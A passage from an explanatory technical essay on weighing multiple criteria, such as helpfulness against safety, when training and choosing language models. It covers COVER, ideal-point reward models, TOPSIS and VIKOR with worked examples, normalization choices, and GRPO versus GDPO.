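where η is the size of the step and the covariance is taken over the model's own answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. A reward rises if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on that reward, and falls if they tend to do badly.

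Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer to a question. One is correct but long and unstructured, and earns only the accuracy reward. The other is wrong but short and clear, and earns the rewards for brevity and clarity. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores twice as high, so each training step makes it more common and average accuracy falls towards zero. Giving accuracy more than half of the total weight would make the correct answer more common instead.

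The covariance law explains only some of the results. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and declined slightly, as the law predicts. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance on less than 1% of prompts, yet it still fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute this mismatch to the fact that the law covers only one step at a time. Their second analysis, of why models differ, suggests that training can stall when a model gives little probability to the best answer or when the gradients from different tokens cancel out. The quantities involved require too much computation to calculate for current models, so this remains a possible explanation.

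A new algorithm, COVER, starts with a weighted sum and tracks the covariance for each reward. When a covariance falls below a chosen target, COVER raises that reward's weight in proportion to the gap. It ignores any surplus, much as goal programming ignores points above a target. The following results are for one of the Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, where a target of zero is equivalent to the plain weighted sum.

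| Covariance target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The improvement from 0.358 to 0.435 is encouraging but modest. The test portion of MATH-500 has only 100 questions, so the gain is about eight more correct answers, averaged over three training runs. Conciseness also fell. At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving accuracy more weight. The timing of the weight changes may matter too, since on IFEval COVER followed instructions better than fixed weights equal to its own average (0.714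 against 0.676), although it scored lower on helpfulness.

COVER worked less well when a reward collapsed quickly. In a summarization task, coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a much lower target of 0.10 reliably helped.

The objective alone does not determine the trade-off that training reaches. Equal weights express the same exchange rate for every model, but in these experiments they led to very different balances between accuracy and brevity. The base model, the training algorithm and the definition of each reward all affected the result. A company that has decided how much helpfulness it would give up for safety therefore still needs to measure both on the finished model.

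### Learning each person's ideal point

The methods above assume that more of each reward is better. Some reward models instead use "ideal point" in Coombs's sense, as the position that a particular person likes best. A prominent example is PAL, a framework that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that Xiong and Singh cite for accommodating diverse groups. In a model of this kind, each answer is a point x in a learned space, each person has an ideal a in the same space, and the reward is

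−‖x − a‖²,

the negative of the squared distance between them. PAL builds each person's ideal as a mixture of a few points that many people share, so it can place a new user after relatively few comparisons.

Suppose one person likes answers of about 100 words and another likes about 400. If each chooses between answers of 150 and 350 words, the first picks the shorter and the second picks the longer. A single reward model that learns equally from both choices will score the two answers the same, which matches neither person's preference. An ideal-point model can infer from these choices that the first person's ideal length is below the 250-word midpoint and the second person's is above it.

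Such an ideal may be attainable, unlike the corner (100, 100), and the model estimates it from people's choices rather than taking it from an analyst or the best available scores. If someone consistently chooses harmful answers, their learned ideal will reflect that, so a developer who wants a minimum level of safety has to impose it separately. The dimensions of the learned space also need not correspond to named criteria such as helpfulness, which makes it hard to read an exchange rate from them.

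A reward for which more is always better is a limiting case of the ideal-point model, because squared distance ranks answers more and more like a weighted sum as the ideal moves further away. For example, if a person's ideal answer were 10,000 words long, the longer of two ordinary answers would always be closer to it.

Even after learning everyone's ideal, a developer must decide how a single model should serve them all. If both people in the example must get the same answer, their distances add up to 300 words for any length from 100 to 400, so minimizing the sum doesn't favor any length in that range. Minimizing the larger distance selects 250 words. The developer again has to choose an exponent, this time to combine distances across people instead of across criteria.

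## TOPSIS and VIKOR: two ways to rank a list of alternatives

Users of compromise programming must choose the exponent p, but TOPSIS and VIKOR fix it in advance. TOPSIS uses p = 2 and also measures the distance from the anti-ideal point. VIKOR combines the distances for p = 1 and infinite p. Both methods start from a finished table of scores, so they suit a company choosing among existing models.

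### TOPSIS step by step

The name stands for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution. Hwang and Yoon (1981), in *Multiple Attribute Decision Making*, introduced the method, which looks for an alternative that is both close to the ideal point and far from the anti-ideal point. If xᵢⱼ is the score of alternative i on criterion j, and there are m alternatives, the steps are as follows:

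1. Divide each score by the root of the sum of squares of its column: rᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ / √(x₁ⱼ² + … + xₘⱼ²).
2. Multiply by the criterion's weight: vᵢⱼ = wⱼrᵢⱼ.
3. Take the best value in each column as the ideal, vⱼ⁺, and the worst as the anti-ideal, vⱼ⁻.
4. Calculate the straight-line distance from each: Dᵢ⁺ = √Σⱼ(vᵢⱼ − vⱼ⁺)² and Dᵢ⁻ = √Σⱼ(vᵢⱼ − vⱼ⁻)².
5. Rank the alternatives by relative closeness, Cᵢ = Dᵢ⁻ / (Dᵢ⁺ + Dᵢ⁻), with the highest first.

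Closeness is 1 at the ideal point and 0 at the anti-ideal point.

For Ash, Birch and Cedar, the square root of the sum of squares is 154 for helpfulness and about 129.5 for safety. Equal weights multiply every distance by the same factor, which cancels out in step 5, so the table omits them.

| Model | Helpfulness, normalized | Safety, normalized | D⁺ | D⁻ | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.623 | 0.540 | 0.077 | **0.104** | **0.574** |
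| Birch | 0.584 | 0.571 | **0.061** | 0.072 | 0.543 |
| Cedar | 0.519 | 0.618 | 0.104 | 0.077 | 0.426 |

Ash ranks first, although Birch is closer to the ideal point. Birch is also the closest of the three models to the anti-ideal point, so no model is both closest to the ideal and farthest from the anti-ideal.

### Why the winner need not be the closest

Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, set out two ways in which alternative j can rank above alternative k. In the first, j is closer to the ideal and farther from the anti-ideal. In the second, j is farther from both, but

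Dⱼ⁺ < Dₖ⁺ × (Dⱼ⁻ / Dₖ⁻).

This means that j's extra distance from the ideal is smaller, in percentage terms, than its extra distance from the anti-ideal. Ash is 28% farther from the ideal than Birch but 44% farther from the anti-ideal, so Ash ranks higher.

TOPSIS can rank an alternative first even when another is closer to the ideal, although a textbook from 2000, quoted by Opricovic and Tzeng, stated that the best alternative is always the closest. In a worked example with five alternatives and three criteria in Wang and Rangaiah's (2025) *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, the winner has a higher closeness score than the runner-up (0.536 against 0.531) but is farther from the ideal (0.204 against 0.188).

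Opricovic and Tzeng mainly object that TOPSIS adds the two distances without a parameter for their relative importance. They regard closeness to the ideal as "the rationale of human choice" and think that distance from the anti-ideal matters only in particular situations. Even a safety-minded company that wants to avoid the worst can't rely on this distance, because a model can be far from the anti-ideal and still have the worst safety score on the list, as Ash does.

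Putting weights on the two distances would not help. If a user multiplies D⁺ by a and D⁻ by b, closeness becomes

bD⁻ / (aD⁺ + bD⁻) = 1 / (1 + (a/b) × (D⁺/D⁻)),

and the order still depends only on D⁺/D⁻. Kuo (2017), in *A modified TOPSIS with a different ranking index*, calls this a flaw. Kuo's alternative treats the two distances as a cost and a benefit in a second, smaller decision problem, which leaves the user with another pair of weights to choose.

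The second distance also changes the exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. The rates below are for small changes from Birch's scores, with the normalization and the two reference points held fixed.

| Ranking by | Value of one safety point, in helpfulness points |
|---|---|
| Distance from the ideal | 1.41 |
| Distance from the anti-ideal | 0.57 |
| Closeness | 0.95 |

Squaring gives more weight to the criterion with the larger gap. For Birch, that is safety when measured from the ideal and helpfulness when measured from the anti-ideal. Measuring from the anti-ideal therefore partly offsets the preference for balance that p = 2 would otherwise create. Moving from Ash to Birch gives up 1.5 points of helpfulness for each point of safety gained. Under the closeness formula, a point of safety is worth 1.6 points of helpfulness at Ash but less than 1.5 for most of the way to Birch, so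 the move doesn't raise the closeness score.

### When TOPSIS rewards imbalance

A theorem in Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski's (2023) *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* makes the formula easier to interpret. Imagine a straight line from the anti-ideal point to the ideal point. By Pythagoras, both distances depend only on how far along this line an alternative is and how far it lies to the side. If a and b are these two quantities as fractions of the line's length L, then

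D⁻ = L√(a² + b²) and D⁺ = L√((1 − a)² + b²).

With equal weights and criteria rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a is the average of an alternative's scores and b is their standard deviation, which measures how uneven they are.

| Model | Along the line (a) | To the side (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 64% | 48% |
| Birch | 54% | 11% |
| Cedar | 36% | 48% |

*Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* (Szczęch and Susmaga, 2025) describes how unevenness affects closeness for alternatives at the same point along the line. Unevenness lowers closeness past the halfway mark, raises it before that mark, and has no effect exactly halfway. Compared with the values they would have on the line itself, unevenness lowers Ash's closeness from 0.644 to 0.574 and raises Cedar's from 0.356 to 0.426.

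The effect can decide a ranking. Suppose the ideal is (1, 1) and the anti-ideal is (0, 0). Among good models, one that scores 0.7 on both helpfulness and safety beats one that scores 1 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, with a closeness of 0.70 against 0.64. Among poor models, one that scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0 on safety beats one that scores 0.3 on both, with a closeness of 0.36 against 0.30. A company might want to favor balanced models always or never, but it is hard to see why it would favor them only among good models.

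Szczęch and Susmaga object that users of standard TOPSIS cannot control this effect, so they add a parameter, ε, to control it. Setting ε to 1 gives the standard method, lower values make unevenness matter more, and higher values make it matter less. In the example, Birch overtakes Ash when ε falls below about 0.6. As ε grows without limit, only the position along the line counts, and the ranking matches that of a weighted sum. Using p = 1 distances instead of straight-line ones also gives the weighted-sum ranking. However, changing ε does not remove the switch at the halfway mark.

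Ranking by D⁺ alone does remove it, because unevenness then always counts against an alternative. Susmaga and colleagues treat this as one of three legitimate ways to rank, along with D⁻ alone and the usual ratio. In the example, Birch ranks first by D⁺, second by the ratio, and last by D⁻.

### VIKOR step by step

VIKOR's name comes from the Serbian for "multicriteria optimization and compromise solution". It measures only from the ideal, but it does so in two ways. For each criterion, let fⱼ⁺ be the best score on the list and fⱼ⁻ the worst. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

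1. Calculate each weighted shortfall as a fraction of the criterion's range: wⱼ(fⱼ⁺ − xᵢⱼ) / (fⱼ⁺ − fⱼ⁻).
2. Add an alternative's weighted shortfalls to get Sᵢ, and take the largest of them as Rᵢ.
3. Rescale S and R so that each runs from 0 for the best alternative to 1 for the worst.
4. Combine them as Qᵢ = v × (rescaled Sᵢ) + (1 − v) × (rescaled Rᵢ), where v is between 0 and 1, and rank the alternatives with the lowest Q first.

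S is the compromise programming distance with p = 1, and R is the distance with p infinite. The parameter v sets the balance between the total shortfall and the largest single shortfall, much as λ does in extended goal programming. Opricovic and Tzeng associate S with the interests of a majority and R with the regret of an opponent. They interpret v above 0.5 as majority voting, v near 0.5 as consensus and v below 0.5 as a veto, and they use 0.5 themselves.

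With weights of 0.5 each, the results for the three models are as follows.

| Model | Weighted helpfulness shortfall | Weighted safety shortfall | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Birch | 0.1875 | 0.3 | **0.4875** | **0.3** | **0** |
| Cedar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Birch has both the smallest total and the smallest maximum, so it wins whatever the value of v.

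VIKOR returns a single winner only if the leader passes two tests. The first, "acceptable advantage", requires the leader's Q to be lower than the runner-up's by at least 1/(J − 1), where J is the number of alternatives. With three models this is 0.5, and Birch leads by 1. The second, "acceptable stability", requires the leader to also be best on S, R or both, and Birch is best on both. If only the second test fails, VIKOR returns the top two alternatives. If the first fails, it returns the leader and every alternative whose Q is within 1/(J − 1) of the leader's.

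The parameter v matters when S and R rank the alternatives differently. Suppose Birch answers 89% of benign requests well instead of 90%, as in the earlier example of a dent in the Pareto front. Its S rises to 0.519, the worst of the three, while its R stays at 0.3, the best.

| Value of v | VIKOR's result |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or lower | Birch alone |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | Birch ranks first, but its lead is too small, so VIKOR proposes all three |
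| 0.5 | All three tie |
| Above 0.5 | Ash and Cedar tie for first place |

A company that cares mainly about the worst shortfall gets Birch, and one that cares mainly about the total gets Ash or Cedar. TOPSIS also balances the total against the worst shortfall, but its squared distances and its use of distance from the anti-ideal fix that balance, so the user has no setting to change or report. A VIKOR user has to state a value of v and can be asked to defend it.

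The example also shows a weakness in VIKOR. A one-point change in helpfulness turned a clear win for Birch into a three-way tie at the usual value of v. Birch originally led on S by only 0.0125, but step 3 stretches any gap between best and worst to the full range from 0 to 1. The test for acceptable advantage therefore doesn't show whether a lead is large in the original units. Its threshold depends only on the length of the list, falling from 0.5 for three models to 0.05 for 21, so it doesn't account for measurement error.

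### A comparison on three mountains

Opricovic and Tzeng compare the methods using an invented example in which a beginner chooses one of three mountains to climb. The climber wants low risk and high altitude and weights them equally.

| Mountain | Risk (1 to 5) | Altitude (metres) | TOPSIS closeness | VIKOR's Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3,000 | **0.762** | 1 |
| A2 | 2 | 3,750 | 0.722 | **0** |
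| A3 | 5 | 4,500 | 0.238 | 1 |

VIKOR selects the middle mountain (A2). TOPSIS selects the lowest and least risky one (A1), although A2 is slightly closer to the ideal by TOPSIS's measure (0.108 against 0.114). Opricovic and Tzeng find it hard to accept A1 as a better compromise than A2. Their objection is fair if a compromise has to lie between the extremes, but a beginner could sensibly prefer the least risky mountain.

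The two methods also normalize scores differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the anti-ideal. When Opricovic and Tzeng gave TOPSIS a linear normalization based on each criterion's range, as in VIKOR, it also selected A2. TOPSIS selected A2 even with its original normalization when they expressed the same risks and altitudes on different scales. In the running example, range normalization likewise makes Birch the TOPSIS winner, with a score of 0.512 against 0.5 for each of the other two models. Ash wins only when the analyst uses both the original normalization and the anti-ideal, and Birch wins otherwise.

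VIKOR also includes a check on how far the weights can change without changing the result. A2 remains the sole compromise for risk weights between 0.415 and 0.630. In the running example, with v = 0.5, Birch ranks first for safety weights from about 0.37 to 0.55. A TOPSIS user could easily make the same check, but it isn't a standard step of TOPSIS.

### The case for TOPSIS

TOPSIS has practical advantages. *A state-of-the-art survey of TOPSIS applications* (Behzadian, Khanmohammadi Otaghsara and colleagues, 2012) describes it as simple in conception and application, and notes that it makes full use of the scores and gives each alternative a number as well as a rank. Anyone can carry out the five steps in a spreadsheet. The ranking is complete, which helps a company that has to release one model, whereas VIKOR may return several. Unlike goal programming, which can rank a dominated alternative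 first, TOPSIS with positive weights never does, because the alternative that dominates it is closer to the ideal and farther from the anti-ideal.

TOPSIS is also very widely used. Behzadian and colleagues reviewed 266 papers from 103 journals, about half of them on supply chains or on design and manufacturing, and some researchers now use TOPSIS to rank language models. Danielson (2023), in *Popularity of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods*, puts the number of TOPSIS papers at over 4,900, compared with about 1,500 for VIKOR. But he argues that a method's popularity often reflects a memorable name and an early start, so these counts are weak evidence of quality. Despite this wide use, Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, still list rank reversal among the method's known problems, along with reference points that may not match what the decision maker needs.

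Çelikbilek and Tüysüz (2020), in *An in-depth review of theory of the TOPSIS method*, tested TOPSIS and VIKOR in 1,000 simulated runs. In each run, they gave 20 students random grades in 10 courses, weighted the courses by random credits, and checked whether each method picked the student with the highest grade point average. TOPSIS did so in 78.8% of runs and VIKOR in 87.9%. They treat the other runs as errors, but a grade point average is a weighted sum, so the test measures how often each method agrees with a weighted sum. Someone who wants balance across courses can have reason to prefer a different student.

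Their other simulations are more informative because they varied how the grades were spread. When the students lay close to the line from the anti-ideal to the ideal, so that some were simply better than others, TOPSIS agreed with the average in 91.8% of runs. When they lay across that line, so that students who were strong in some courses were weak in others, agreement fell to 61.0%. VIKOR's agreement with the average fell less, from 95.1% to 83.2%. Ash, Birch and Cedar also lie across the line, as models on a Pareto front often do. A company that uses TOPSIS on such a list should report D⁺ beside the closeness score, so that readers can see whether the winner ranks first because it is far from the anti-ideal.

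## Normalization: how rescaling sets the exchange rate between values

Normalization changes the result in the same way as a weight does. With the same scores and weights, TOPSIS ranked Ash first using its original normalization and Birch first using VIKOR's.

### Four formulas and their exchange rates

For a score x on one criterion, the usual choices are as follows.

| Normalization | Formula | Where the constants come from |
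|---|---|---|
| Range | (x − min) / (max − min) | The worst and best scores on the list |
| Vector | x / √(x₁² + … + xₘ²) | All the scores on the list |
| Standard deviation | (x − mean) / standard deviation | All the scores on the list |
| Fixed endpoints | (x − L) / (U − L) | Two levels that the decision maker chooses |

Three of these formulas subtract a constant before dividing. The constant is the same for every model, so it cancels out of any shortfall and only the divisor matters. If D_H and D_S are the divisors for helpfulness and safety, a point of safety reduces the p = 1 distance by w_S/D_S and a point of helpfulness reduces it by w_H/D_H. A point of safety is therefore worth

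(w_S / w_H) × (D_H / D_S)

points of helpfulness. Halving the safety divisor has the same effect as doubling the safety weight. With equal weights, the four formulas give these rates for Ash, Birch and Cedar.

| Normalization | Helpfulness divisor | Safety divisor | Value of one safety point | Winner at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 16 | 10 | 1.60 | Birch |
| Vector | 154.0 | 129.5 | 1.19 | Ash |
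| Standard deviation | 6.60 | 4.11 | 1.61 | Birch |
| Fixed endpoints, 0 and 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | Ash |

As before, Ash wins at any exchange rate below 1.5, Birch from 1.5 to about 1.67, and Cedar above that. If the company instead fixed the endpoints at 40 and 100 for helpfulness and 70 and 100 for safety, the divisors would be 60 and 30. A point of safety would then be worth two points of helpfulness, and Cedar would win.

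The divisors matter more as p rises, because the rate becomes

[(w_S × D_H) / (w_H × D_S)]ᵖ × (d_S / d_H)^(p−1),

where d_S and d_H are the shortfalls in the original points. At p = 2, range normalization therefore multiplies the rate by 1.6², or 2.56.

### The even trade inside range normalization

Measured from the best scores on the list, with range normalization and equal weights, the distances are as follows.

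| Model | p = 1 | p = 2 | p infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birch | **0.975** | **0.708** | **0.6** |
| Cedar | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Birch wins at all three exponents, whereas the unscaled percentages, measured from (100, 100), gave three different winners. Much of this agreement comes from the normalization, so it doesn't show that the result is robust.

Ash and Cedar each have a distance of exactly 1 because of how the formula normalizes scores. When there are two criteria and no model is dominated, the model with the best score on one criterion has the worst score on the other. Its normalized shortfalls are 0 and 1, so with equal weights the two extreme models always tie. Suppose Cedar answered only 60% of benign requests well instead of 80%. It would be much worse but would still tie with Ash, because a safety point would be worth 3.6 points of helpfulness instead of 1.6. Dividing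 by the standard deviation would raise the rate to about 3.8.

With equal weights, range normalization therefore treats going all the way from Ash to Cedar as an even trade. The formula gets this exchange rate, 10 points of safety for 16 of helpfulness, from the models that happen to be on the list, though someone might also believe it is the right rate.

### Units and the zero of the scale

Normalization is supposed to make the choice of units irrelevant. Opricovic and Tzeng check this by replacing a score f with af + b, where a is positive. Converting metres to kilometres only rescales the score, so b is 0, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies it by 1.8 and adds 32. Under range normalization, the b's cancel in the subtractions and the a's cancel in the division, so the result stays the same. It also stays the same if the analyst normalizes by the standard deviation, or by fixed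 endpoints that are converted to the new units too.

Vector normalization passes the test only when b is zero. Its divisor is based on the sum of the squared scores, so it changes when the scale's zero point moves. Opricovic and Tzeng make this point, and it explains why the TOPSIS winner in their mountain example changed when they used other scales.

In the running example, a model that refused requests at random half the time would score 50 for safety, so the company might report safety as points above 50. The safety scores would then become 20, 24 and 30, and the safety divisor would fall from 129.5 to 43.3.

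| Model | TOPSIS closeness, safety as a percentage | TOPSIS closeness, safety as points above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | **0.574** | 0.310 |
| Birch | 0.543 | 0.440 |
| Cedar | 0.426 | **0.690** |

The order reverses, although no model has changed and every gap in safety is as wide as before. The ratio of the divisors, which is the exchange rate at p = 1, has tripled from 1.19 to 3.56. Recording failures instead of successes has a similar effect. If the company minimises the percentage of harmful requests that each model fails to refuse, the ratio is 3.46 and Cedar wins. If it also records failures for helpfulness, the ratio falls to 0.51 and Ash wins.

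Vector normalization would work even worse for learned rewards, which have no natural zero. Adding a large enough constant to every safety reward would leave safety with almost no effect on the result.

### What comparisons of normalizations have found

*Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* (2026) used TOPSIS to rank ten invented alternatives under seven normalizations, with equal weights on two benefit criteria and two cost criteria. Two alternatives were always in the top three, but another, A5, ranked anywhere from first to ninth depending on the normalization. A5 scored 80 on a benefit where no other alternative exceeded 23, and 50 on a cost where no other exceeded 12.

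Much of the variation came from how each formula turned a cost into something to maximise. Some subtracted the normalized cost from 1, and others used the reciprocal, 1/x.

| Normalization | A5's rank with subtraction | A5's rank with reciprocals |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 7th | 1st |
| Division by the maximum | 3rd | 2nd |
| Division by the sum | 9th | 1st |
| Range | 3rd | Not tested |

The paper's results show that reciprocals penalise high costs less and so tend to raise A5's rank, although its discussion suggests the opposite. Reciprocals bring high costs closer together. With costs running from 6 to 50, a cost of 10 is 9% of the way from best to worst under subtraction and 45% of the way under reciprocals, so A5's cost of 50 stands out less.

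The paper's data deliberately include extreme scores, so they show how much normalization can matter, not how much it usually does. When the paper cut A5's score from 80 to 40, A5 dropped one to four places depending on the formula, while most other alternatives moved at most one place.

Earlier studies have mostly looked for the best normalization. Bouhedja, Bouhedja and Benselhoub (2024), in *Testing the suitability of vector normalization procedure in TOPSIS method*, reviewed sixteen comparisons, eight of which favoured vector normalization for TOPSIS. Others favoured dividing by the sum, or range normalization for lists of five or fewer. One of the earliest comparisons found an alternative that ranked first under one normalization and last under another.

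Bouhedja and colleagues then compared twelve normalizations on a choice among six wheel loaders, and vector normalization again came first. This is weak support for it, because they favored the formula whose final scores varied least across the loaders, and a formula that gave every loader the same score would have done best. Many of the earlier comparisons used correlations between rankings or an index of consistency. These measure how closely the formulas' results agree, but a formula can agree with most of the others and still set an exchange rate that the decision maker would reject.

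Standardising the normalization would not make the methods produce the same rankings either. Ersoy and Keleş (2024), in *Comparison of multi-criteria decision-making methods with the same normalization procedure*, applied eight ranking methods that share a linear normalization to three published problems. When five energy sources were compared using equal weights, four methods put one source at the top, three put another there, and one put a third there. Among eight robots, one came third, fourth, fifth or last depending on the method.

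### Equal say between moral theories

The most careful defence of a particular normalization comes from moral philosophy. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is that this person should choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness, where choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. To calculate it, the person multiplies the option's choice-worthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds the results.

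Trading off moral theories requires a common unit, which the theories don't provide. Average utilitarianism forbids halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population, while total utilitarianism requires it. Neither theory determines whether making this trade is more wrong under average utilitarianism than refusing it is under total utilitarianism. Economists face the same problem when they compare how strongly two people want something.

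Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for a solution in the statistics of each theory's scores. Ted Lockhart had already proposed range normalization, so that the best and worst options in a situation are equally far apart on every theory. Amartya Sen had objected that an analyst could just as fairly equalise the distance from the worst option to the mean, and Andrew Sepielli had asked why not the distance from the mean to the best. Both objections were that equalising the range is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add three candidates:

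- the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean;
- the mean absolute deviation from the median;
- the mean absolute difference between pairs of options.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively choose to normalize by the variance. Their main argument starts from a "principle of equal say", which requires that no theory get more influence than another merely because of the units its scores are written in. They make the principle precise in two ways. Under the first, different reasonable assumptions lead to the variance, the range or the deviation from the median. Under the second, they lead to the variance or the mean difference. Only the variance appears in both lists, and they think it follows from the most natural assumptions each time. The argument also forms the basis of a chapter of the book *Moral Uncertainty*.

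The distance formula of compromise programming helps explain the first list. It can measure how far a theory's scores are from complete indifference, meaning the nearest set of scores that are all equal. With p = 2, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. With p = 1, it is proportional to the mean absolute deviation from the median, and with p infinite, it is half the range. Choosing among these three normalizations therefore means choosing another exponent. All three give an exchange rate of about 1.6 for Ash, Birch and Cedar, but their rates can differ widely on longer lists.

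Suppose that 1 option in 100 is wrong on one theory and 50 are wrong on another, and that each theory treats the rest as equally good. Range normalization makes the gap between right and wrong the same size on both theories. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it about 10 on the first and 2 on the second, so the rare prohibition counts five times as much as the common one. This is fair in that a theory that forbids few options gets more influence over the choices where it does forbid something. It is less clear why an act should become more seriously wrong, relative to what another theory forbids, because the theory that forbids it permits so much else.

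### Objections to equalising variance

Someone who worked on the project with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord later raised doubts about it in an online essay, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The essay concludes that none of the normalizations was clearly superior in every way, and that range normalization, "simplistic though it is", had the best formal properties.

One of those properties concerns duplicate options. Listing an option twice leaves the best and worst scores the same but can change the variance. In the example above, describing the one forbidden option as ten minor variants would reduce its gap from about 10 to about 3.5, even though the theory's judgment would not change. A probability distribution over the options could prevent this by dividing the original option's share among the variants, but someone would have to supply it.

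Irrelevant information causes a related problem. Someone who can base choices on the colour of a proposal's ink has more policies available than someone who cannot. The extra policies do not affect range normalization, but they can change the variance even if every theory treats the colour as irrelevant. This would make it hard to leave irrelevant details out of an analysis.

Range normalization is also doubtful, according to the essay, because the worst possible outcome affects every decision even if nobody would ever choose it. One commenter suggested giving a dollar the same value on every theory instead, which would tie the scales to realistic choices but can give strange results for theories on which money hardly matters. Another pointed out that variance is easier to estimate from a sample of options than an extreme is.

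Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject normalizing afresh in each decision, because they prove that this can produce cycles with any of these methods. When there are only two options, each method gives every theory the same gap between them, so the decision becomes a vote weighted by credence. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories that rank options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. The person would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to normalize once, over all the decisions the person might face.

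Range normalization on a short list of AI models is the kind they reject, because it sets a new scale for every list. The closest equivalent of the version they prefer would be to normalize against a fixed set of reference models, or between fixed endpoints that the company uses for every release.

The argument for equal influence is also weaker for helpfulness and safety than for moral theories. Moral theories are rival accounts of what matters, and a person's credences already express how much to trust each. A company can investigate how serious the effects of a harmful answer and a needless refusal are, and fairness doesn't require the two criteria to have equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that their method might help a government weigh wellbeing against environmental damage, but they call this more speculative. The method seems most useful as a fallback when people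 have no better information about the exchange rate.

### GRPO and GDPO

GRPO normalizes the weighted sum of an answer's rewards by the standard deviation of that sum across the group of answers to the same prompt. The result is the answer's "advantage", which determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. Since all the rewards share one divisor, the exchange rate between them is the ratio of their weights in the original units. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that the reward with the largest scale can then dominate.

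GDPO, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in January 2026, normalizes each reward first. For reward k, an answer gets

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ) / (standard deviation of rₖ),

with both statistics taken over the group. GDPO then adds w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ and normalizes the totals once more across the whole training batch. The last step keeps the advantages at a stable size when a developer adds rewards, and without it some runs failed to converge. It treats all the rewards alike, so it doesn't affect the exchange rate between them.

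The *GDPO* paper explains the difference with two answers and two pass-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the total rewards are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71 because the standard deviation has also doubled. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so passing both tests has twice the effect of passing one.

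GDPO does not always recover the information lost by adding rewards. The GDPO paper gives an example of three answers with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one test and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and states that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. With equal weights, GDPO gives them zero advantages, as GRPO does, because each answer passes exactly one test and the normalized rewards cancel. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that GDPO can give different advantages to answers with equal totals when totals vary within the group.

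GDPO's exchange rate is the ratio of the weights multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations, so it varies across prompts and during training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already reweighted rewards by their variance so that they would contribute evenly, and it presents avoiding manual tuning as an advantage. But the developer still gets an exchange rate, which now depends on how well the model is doing.

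### How rarity changes the price of a failure

For a pass-fail reward, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of answers that pass. After normalization, the gap between a pass and a fail is 1 divided by the standard deviation. With 16 answers in the group, the normalized rewards are as follows.

| Answers that pass | Each passing answer gets | Each failing answer gets | Gap |
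|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 4.13 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 4.13 |
| 16 | 0 | No answer fails | None |

*GDPO* calculates the standard deviation in its own examples with a divisor of one less than the number of answers, which would make the two gaps 4.00 and 1.94 and leave their ratio unchanged. The squares of the normalized rewards sum to 16 in each of the first three rows, so each reward has the same total influence, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose.

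Suppose the two rewards are for helpfulness and safety, with equal weights. One answer is helpful but unsafe, and another is safe but unhelpful. GRPO treats them alike. Under GDPO, if 15 of the 16 answers are safe and 8 are helpful, the unsafe answer gets −2.87 and the unhelpful one gets −0.74. If only 8 are safe and 15 are helpful, these numbers swap. GDPO therefore penalizes a safety failure less when half of the model's answers are unsafe than when only one is, which few developers who set equal weights would intend.

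### Results for tool use and mathematics

The NVIDIA researchers first trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format. They trained each model five times with each method and tested it on a public benchmark of tool use.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
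| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation keeps the difference between totals of 1 and 2. The smaller model trained with it had an accuracy of 29.3% and never learned the format.

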